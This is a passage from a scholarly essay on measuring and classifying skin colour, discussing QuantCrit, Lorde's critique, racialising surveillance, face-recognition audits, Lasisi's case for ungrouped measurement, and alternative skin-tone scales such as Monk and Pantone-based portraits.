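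Their border study also limits the use of colour, using skin tones to find pictures and not as "units of measure". This protects the migrants in the pictures from being sorted by colour. As a general rule, though, it would forbid the sibling and basketball studies, which had to assign a colour to each person. For research on colourism, a better rule would let researchers classify people by colour to study how others treat them, but not to judge their worth or ability.

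Finally, Lutz and colleagues have human coders check the images that the software flags. The software may spare the coders some of the most hateful material. Human judgement works well for checking flagged images, but it would not make skin-tone labels reliable, because raters' perceptions of race affect the tones they choose.

These conditions all concern the researchers. Lutz and colleagues also call for "rigorous care for studied populations", but do not explain what that would require or how much say the people in the pictures should have.

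### QuantCrit

QuantCrit, short for quantitative critical race theory, offers broader principles. Critical race theory began in legal studies and holds that racism is built into institutions and is not only a matter of individual prejudice. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (Le, Angell and colleagues, 2025), citing Gillborn and colleagues (2018), explains how QuantCrit applies this to statistics. In this view, numbers are not neutral, because people choose the categories and methods behind them, and those choices can conceal or reinforce racism. Researchers should, on the same view, examine those choices, give weight to the experience of the people affected and use numbers to challenge injustice.

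Le and colleagues applied these ideas to the category "Asian" in American physics courses. They used test results from 16,810 students in 493 courses and divided Asian students into 19 subgroups. At the end of the courses, the estimated average scores of the highest- and lowest-scoring subgroups differed by 15.4 percentage points, a difference hidden by a single average for all Asian students. The lowest-scoring subgroup finished at about the level where the highest-scoring one had started, a gap of roughly a semester of teaching.

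Small subgroups produce unreliable averages, as audits with ten skin tones also find. Le and colleagues used a multilevel model, which deals with this by moving each group's estimate towards the overall average. In its simplest form,

estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average, with w = B/(B + V/n),

where B is the variance between groups, V is the variance within them and n is the number of people in the group. If B is 16 and V is 400, a group of 25 has a w of 0.5, so a group average 10 points below the overall average becomes an estimate only 5 points below it. A group of 400 has a w of 0.94 and hardly moves. This avoids false alarms about small groups, but it can also make a real disadvantage look smaller.

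Finer categories can create new stereotypes if readers assume the gaps between groups are natural. Le and colleagues therefore describe each group's history. For example, many recent Indian immigrants came as skilled workers, while many Vietnamese, Cambodian and Hmong families arrived as refugees. By the same principle, researchers studying skin tone would explain why they chose their scale, who rated the skin, and what might have caused any gap they found.

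Le and colleagues also describe their own backgrounds. One of them grew up in Vietnam and taught physics there. Such statements help readers see what an author might notice or overlook, but they cannot make a measurement more accurate. Watson-Daniels likewise warns against both dismissing the experience of people from racial minorities and assuming that it makes every one of them an expert on racism.

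QuantCrit is more useful for questioning categories than for choosing between explanations. A researcher who assumes that racism is a cause still needs a study that could show otherwise. The comparison of brothers was such a study, and its results fit inherited inequality better than discrimination by individual skin tone.

### Lorde's warning and the replies

Lutz and colleagues quote the poet Audre Lorde to raise the best-known objection to their own project, that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house." They do not try to refute it, and they leave open whether anyone needs to quantify skin tones.

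Lorde gave this warning in 1979 at a feminist conference in New York that had made little room for Black, poor or lesbian women. She was criticising a movement for repeating the exclusions it opposed, not writing about measurement. She also accepted that the master's tools might bring temporary victories. Applied to skin colour, her warning means that classifying people by colour to fight racism may strengthen the habit of seeing people by colour.

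Defenders of colour measurement can reply that some of its tools did not come from racial classification. This is true of colour quantisation but not of numbered skin-colour scales.

Supporters of these proposals can also point to cases where people used such tools against their original purpose. Census officials recorded people as "Black" or "Mulatto" for a segregated society, and economists now use those records to document how colourism disadvantaged women. Day used the methods of physical anthropology to challenge the field's predictions. These cases show that a classification does not determine the conclusions people draw from it, but they do not show that it is harmless, since the census labels were used in a segregated country long before anyone used them to study discrimination.

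Men's basketball provides the best evidence that measurement can change behaviour. Researchers classified players and referees by race and published the bias they found, and the bias then disappeared. This is only one case, the researchers used race rather than skin tone, and referees are unusually easy to monitor. In the women's league, the same publicity may have created a bias.

Lorde's warning applies most clearly to efforts to prove equality by measurement. Day's choice of the "best families" suggests how much she felt she had to satisfy White readers' standards. Her families' claim to equal rights would have been just as good if they had been less healthy or less prosperous. Du Bois had given that claim a firmer basis, which no measurement could have overturned, when he wrote in 1904 that "all men, black and brown and white, are brothers".

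Studies of discrimination avoid this trap because they measure how people are treated, not whether they deserve equal treatment. But Lorde was also right that such tools have limits. If most of the income gap among African American men came from what their families had been denied, fair treatment by employers would not have closed it. The sibling study suggests affirmative action or reparations as possible remedies, but these depend on political decisions that measuring skin colour cannot settle.

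## Proposals to abandon or replace colour categories

Lutz and colleagues leave open whether quantifying skin tones is necessary. Other scholars doubt that it can be harmless. In *Color Protocols*, a collection of 18 essays on colour technology, Kane and Zeitlin-Wu (2025) start from the premise that encoding race is "an intrinsic aspect of chromatic technologies". They ask how people can turn colour into indexes and standards without the harm that "seems inevitable".

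Colour quantisation has no known racial origins, so it goes too far to call a link to racial classification "intrinsic" to all colour technology. The link is more plausible for tools that assign colours to people, but critics of those tools disagree about what to do. Some would stop measuring people's colour altogether. Others would keep measuring but drop the categories, or would redesign the reference colours and their numbering.

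### Race fixed on the body

The psychiatrist Frantz Fanon wrote of a white child who saw him and cried "Look, a Negro!" Fanon called the effect of such moments epidermalization, which Simone Browne, a scholar of the African diaspora, explains as "the imposition of race on the body". Browne applies the idea to surveillance in *Dark Matters* (2015). In the opening chapter, *Introduction, and Other Dark Matters*, she calls surveillance racialising when it hardens the boundaries between races, often with discriminatory results.

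Her examples begin in eighteenth-century New York, long before cameras. Enslaved Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people there had to carry a lit lantern if they walked the streets more than an hour after sunset without a white companion. In 1783, officials listed about 3,000 people who had freed themselves from slavery and were leaving the city, mostly on British ships. Their ledger, the Book of Negroes, recorded scars, disabilities and fractions of ancestry ("fine girl, ¾ white"). It tied a person's right to travel to a description of their body.

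Browne finds the same habit in biometrics, the automated identification of people by their bodies. She discusses an industry report that used pictures of the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise as the prototypical Black man and white man. A program built on that comparison would apply its makers' idea of what each race looks like rather than discover anyone's race.

Browne (2010), in *Digital Epidermalization*, calls for a "critical biometric consciousness" that would let people refuse such thinking. In her later book, she finds precedents among enslaved people, who resisted being watched by forging passes, singing warnings about patrols and stretching vines across roads to trip the patrollers' horses.

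Browne writes that slave passes and branding "anticipate" modern surveillance. The claim is that they are alike in structure, which can be true even if no engineer copied a slave pass. Greene, in *Digital Dark Matters*, a review of Browne's book, describes racialising surveillance as an empirical phenomenon. If so, a researcher can check whether a particular system treats people unequally, whatever its origins.

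The Book of Negroes also complicates the case for refusal. People who had escaped slavery wanted to be listed in it because an entry helped them leave New York, even though the entries exposed women's bodies to officials. At a tavern in the city, they argued for their inclusion against those who claimed them as property.

### Whether visibility is a trap

The philosopher Michel Foucault wrote that "visibility is a trap", because people who know they may be watched can be controlled. In *Coded Exposure*, Benjamin (2019) asks how this applies to race. Some technologies fail to detect Black people, and others are used to monitor them too closely. Police use of face recognition could do both. Researchers at Georgetown Law obtained more than 10,000 pages of records from over 100 US police departments and found that African Americans were over-represented in the face databases. They also cited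 studies in which the software was especially bad at recognising Black faces.

Joy Buolamwini, who later led the *Gender Shades* audit, found that the software she was using detected her face only when she wore a white mask. She wanted systems that work for everyone, but Ruha Benjamin asks what it means to become "more accurately identifiable" in an unjust society, and concludes that inclusion is often "a form of unwanted exposure".

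Her best historical case is Polaroid's ID-2 camera, which had a button to boost the flash. The authorities in apartheid South Africa used it to take clearer pictures of Black citizens for the passbooks that restricted their movements. A camera that photographed dark skin badly would have been less useful to the state. However, the pass laws were older than the camera, so the better pictures helped an existing system of control.

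More recently, Zimbabwe's government contracted a Chinese company to run face recognition on millions of citizens, partly so that the company's database could identify different ethnicities more clearly. The usual remedy for a shortage of dark-skinned faces in a dataset is to collect more of them, but Benjamin points out that the people in this database had no rights over the data. Her evidence doesn't support her further claim that Zimbabwe is making Chinese officials better at criminalising Black people, because she gives no example of an arrest or police search that used the data.

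A fairer system could harm more people if it is used more widely. Suppose that police cameras scan 100,000 dark-skinned people a month and wrongly match one in 1,000, or 100 people, to a suspect. Engineers then halve the error rate, which reduces the number to 50. If the improvement persuades the city to install four times as many cameras, 400,000 scans will produce 200 wrong matches, and twice as many innocent people as before the improvement will have to explain themselves to the police.

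Benjamin does not measure whether greater accuracy leads to wider use. A police force might expand its cameras regardless of accuracy, in which case more accurate software would do less damage.

### What the auditors reply

In a passage Benjamin quotes, Buolamwini answers the argument for refusal by asking what happens to the innocent people these systems identify as suspects if nobody improves the systems "and they continue to be used". Refusing to measure an error does not prevent it and makes it harder to prove.

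A Hewlett-Packard webcam shows the difficulty of abandoning colour categories. In 2009 users found that it turned to follow a white face but stopped when a person with dark skin came into view. The company blamed low light, but one video could not establish whether the light or the skin was responsible. Testing the company's explanation would require filming people with lighter and darker skin under the same lamp, recording their skin tones and counting the failures. Ellis Monk told Fortune (2022) that there would be "huge issues" if companies did not test products across the whole range of skin tones.

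Evidence does not guarantee a remedy, though. Benjamin recounts that Black parents in the United States complained about school photographs that blurred their children's features. Film manufacturers did not take full notice until makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that the browns of their products looked wrong too. She also warns of the "datafication of injustice", in which the search for more data delays action on what people already know. She was writing about genetic studies of educational success, but the warning also applies to repeated audits of a product that has already failed earlier ones.

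Error rates also don't measure the harm a system does when it works. Din and Magnet ask why a technology that deepens inequality does not count as a failure. In a 2021 lawsuit that Inquest describes, activists in California objected to Clearview AI, which collects people's photographs and sells face recognition to law enforcement agencies. They said fear of being identified had made them more reluctant to speak freely. Perfect accuracy on every skin tone would not remove that fear and might increase it.

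The auditors are therefore right about products that people need to work. Refusing to test pulse oximeters on dark skin would only leave patients with readings that miss low blood oxygen. Benjamin is right about systems that do harm even when they work correctly. A researcher persuaded by Benjamin would start studying a police camera by finding out whose faces are on the watch list, where the cameras are and how many people the police stop. She would not give the developer labelled dark-skinned faces to train on. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles did something similar in its "People's Audit", which surveyed residents about their experiences of policing and harassment.

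Refusing usually carries less risk for researchers than for the people they study. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began asking some asylum seekers, mainly East Africans, for saliva, hair and nails to try to check where they came from. Giving samples was officially voluntary, but caseworkers could count a refusal against an applicant's credibility. They could not make it the main reason for rejecting a claim. Polaroid employees had more power. The chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams helped to found a workers' movement against the company's business in South Africa, and Polaroid left the country after seven years of pressure.

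### Lasisi's case for measurement

The anthropologist Tina Lasisi objects to sorting skin colour into categories, but not to measuring it. In *The constraints of racialization*, she argues that racial classification makes Europeans look more varied than everyone else. The Fitzpatrick scale, for example, devotes most of its types to white skin. Yet in worldwide measurements of light reflected from skin, European populations have the narrowest range of colour, while many populations that the scale would simply call "brown" or "black" vary more.

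Hair is an even clearer example. People distinguish blond, light brown and medium brown hair in everyday language, but tend to treat black hair as one colour. Chemical analysis shows that the amount of eumelanin, the brown-black pigment, varies more within black hair than across those three lighter categories combined. A researcher who starts with the colour names will therefore look for differences among the lighter shades and miss the larger ones within black hair.

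The number of categories also changes from study to study, with little justification. Charles Davenport and his wife thought that "blue/grey and brown" were enough for eyes. A modern forensic DNA tool adds an intermediate class, and a genetic study of Latin Americans used five categories. The underlying pigment varies continuously in every case.

Colour words can lead scientists to ask the wrong question. In the mid-twentieth century, some researchers were puzzled that dark skin was common where the sun is strongest, since a black surface absorbs more light than a white one, which should be a disadvantage in the heat. Lasisi traces the puzzle to the words "black" and "white", which suggest total absorption and total reflection. Melanin does absorb light, but this protects the skin by stopping ultraviolet before it can do damage deeper down.

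She separates classification from valuation, which treats some variants as better than others. Dermatologists, for instance, define "woolly hair" as an abnormality in which people who are not Black grow strongly coiled hair. Two people could therefore have hair with the same measured curvature, and only one of them would be diagnosed with a medical condition. Measuring curvature would expose this inconsistency, but someone would still have to decide to abandon the diagnosis.

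Lasisi also questions the widely cited claim that people everywhere prefer lighter skin. Its supporters rely partly on a survey of 312 societies with recorded ideals of beauty, but only 51 of the records mention skin colour. She takes this to mean that most societies attach no importance to skin colour. The survey cannot show that either, since some ethnographers may not have asked about it. She is right, however, that a pattern among 51 societies cannot establish a universal preference.

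### When researchers group the readings again

According to Lasisi, objective measurement with instruments has helped advance research on the genetics of skin colour and reveal how much variation in Africa earlier work had missed. But she warns that new methods may merely "give subjectivity the appearance of objectivity".

This can happen as soon as a researcher sorts the readings into groups. In a hypothetical example, a medical sensor reads 0.1 points too high for every unit of lightness (L\*) below 50. Two teams each test it on five people and call everyone below 50 "dark".

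| Team | L\* of the people tested | Average error in the "dark" group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48, 46, 34, 32, 30 | 1.2 points |
| Second | 48, 47, 46, 45, 44 | 0.4 points |

Both teams measured skin accurately and used the same boundary. The second would still report an error only a third as large as the first, because the people grouped as "dark" differ greatly in skin lightness between the two studies. If both teams published the individual readings, anyone could plot error against lightness and find the same straight line.

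Instruments therefore avoid the problem only if researchers leave the readings ungrouped, and the history of colour measurement gives little reason to assume that they will. Davenport sorted the fine readings from his spinning top into five classes, and many researchers reduce ITA, a continuous angle, to six.

Grouping is sometimes unavoidable, as when a doctor has to decide whether to use a laser. A researcher who accepts Lasisi's argument would base the boundary on the outcome, such as the melanin level at which burns become common, and would also publish the ungrouped readings. She would also stop citing studies whose categories have no justification, because Lasisi does not expect better data alone to stop bad work.

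None of this helps much with studies of discrimination, which need the colour that other people perceive.

### Scales that put white skin first

In *Countering Racial Bias in Computer Graphics Research*, Kim, Rushmeier and colleagues (2022) object to numbering skin tones from light to dark. The Fitzpatrick scale calls the palest skin type I, which they argue ranks European features first. They write that other scales place white skin at zero and so measure all other skin by its distance from white. They include von Luschan's scale among these, but its lightest tile is number 1, so it belongs with Fitzpatrick's.

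Their evidence of bias in computer graphics is strong. They found 19 publications that claimed to depict "skin" or "human faces" but showed only white people. They also found 41 publications that showed only straight or wavy hair, and two that tried to depict tightly coiled African hair. Graphics researchers had concentrated on translucency, the glow from light that enters skin and comes out again, which is the dominant visual feature only of young, pale skin.

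The evidence that numbering contributed to this is much weaker. Kim and colleagues cite a paper that measured Fitzpatrick types III and IV but showed only white skin in its final images. They also offer a simpler explanation, that researchers took images of themselves. When Barrett and colleagues reversed the order of the tones in their labelling experiment, the effect was small. The melanin index gives darker skin higher numbers and L\* gives it lower ones, and a critic could object to either order.

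Kim and colleagues propose placing skin tones on a quarter of a circle. Each tone gets two coordinates, a and b, with

a² + b² = 1.

One end of the skin-tone range is (1, 0), the other is (0, 1), and a tone halfway between them is about (0.71, 0.71). Every point is the same distance from the origin, so no tone has a larger magnitude than another and neither end ranks first.

The design keeps the ranking in the scale, although the notation no longer shows it. Because a determines b, the scale still has only one dimension, and a program can restore the order by sorting on a. Averaging also becomes awkward, because the midpoint of the two ends, (0.5, 0.5), is not on the circle. Kim and colleagues say their main purpose is to start a discussion, and the design works well for that.

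Kim and colleagues advise graphics researchers to report melanin concentration directly instead of a Fitzpatrick type, use scales with several dimensions, and state which kinds of skin and hair a method can depict. They also advise researchers to recruit people who have the features they are modelling. They list questions that the field has neglected, such as where the blue tones in Black skin come from.

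### Ten colours and a box of crayons

The objection to numbering also applies to the Monk scale, which gives the number 1 to its lightest colour. The Amsterdam-based Racism and Technology Center criticised the scale's ambition in *Representing skin tone, or Google's hubris versus the simplicity of Crayola* (2023). The piece presents the scale as one of Google's ways of countering bias in AI, and its title contrasts the scale with the products of Crayola, which in 2020 had released a box of skin-coloured crayons with names such as almond and rose.

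Auditors need a fixed palette because two teams must use the same reference colours to compare results, whereas a child can mix crayons or ignore some of them. But the charge of hubris would be fair against anyone who presented ten colours as a cure, since a scale can help to locate a failure, and engineers then have to repair it. According to Google, its researcher Courtney Heldreth called skin tone a "social-technical problem" and not only a technical one, so the company did not claim that the palette was enough.

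Companies often respond to criticism by building something new. Bhattacharjee and Ribes (2025) study this practice among technologists in *Technical Responses To Critique*, with cameras tuned to diverse skin tones as their example. Google's move from the Fitzpatrick types to the Monk scale fits the pattern. A better palette does not address doubts about whether software should classify faces at all.

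### Portraits with Pantone numbers

The Brazilian artist Angélica Dass used far more than ten colours to describe skin. In *Humanæ*, a portrait series she began in 2012, each person stands against a plain background that matches their skin. Dass digitally samples an area of the skin and uses software to find the nearest colour in the Pantone system, a commercial standard for printing inks. She labels the portrait with that colour's number, such as "Pantone 61-8 C" for one pale man.

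The critic Alejandro Castellote, whom Rossi quotes, argues that Pantone's primary colours have the same importance as its mixed ones, so the numbers weaken the false superiority of some races over others. Kim and colleagues also recommend a Pantone-based scale inspired by Dass, because it has several dimensions and its makers designed it to describe skin's appearance rather than its tendency to burn.

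Rossi is less sure. He first considers the portraits as a parody of racial science, recalling the naturalist Louis Agassiz, who photographed people in Brazil in the 1860s to classify them. But he finds an "unsettling literalness" in the matching. In his reading, sorting people by industrial colour absorbs the older sorting by race, and the political problem becomes one of getting the shades right.

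The numbers support part of his doubt. Rossi writes that no two Pantone numbers repeat, but he also says the system has 1,114 colours and cites a 2018 article about 4,000 portraits. If Dass used only those colours, many people must share a number. She still assigns each person one of a finite set of colours, though the set is far larger than von Luschan's and does not run in a single line from light to dark.

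People can still be sorted by colour without a linear scale. Rossi describes a 1928 article in *Women's Wear Daily* that told women to sit in a circle with their friends, arranged from cool to warm colouring, so that the group could analyse and classify each of them. The circle had no highest position, but it was meant to make the differences between types more pronounced.

Rossi's argument shows that more shades are not enough, but not that Dass's portraits do the same thing as racial science, since Dass does not rank people or infer ancestry or character from a number. A researcher who borrowed Dass's approach would get a closer match to each person's skin, including its hue, but would still have to control the lighting when taking the sample and explain the need to assign people colours at all.

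Dass's colours come from real people's skin, whereas *Algorithmic Images and Recursive Epidermalization* (Karriem, 2025), a chapter of *Color Protocols*, considers realistic generated images of people who do not exist. Karriem argues that a photograph keeps some connection to light from a real event, but a generated image only has to be believable, and what viewers believe depends on stereotypes. He concludes that generated images are "necessarily" more biased than the photographs they imitate.

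Karriem's mechanism is plausible, but "necessarily" is too strong. The two generators that Thong and colleagues examined reproduced almost exactly the imbalance between redder and yellower skin in their training photographs. That comparison covers only hue, and stereotypes may well enter through clothing, setting or expression. Testing Karriem's claim would require comparing a generator's pictures with its training photographs as well as with the population, because only the first comparison can show whether the generator added bias.
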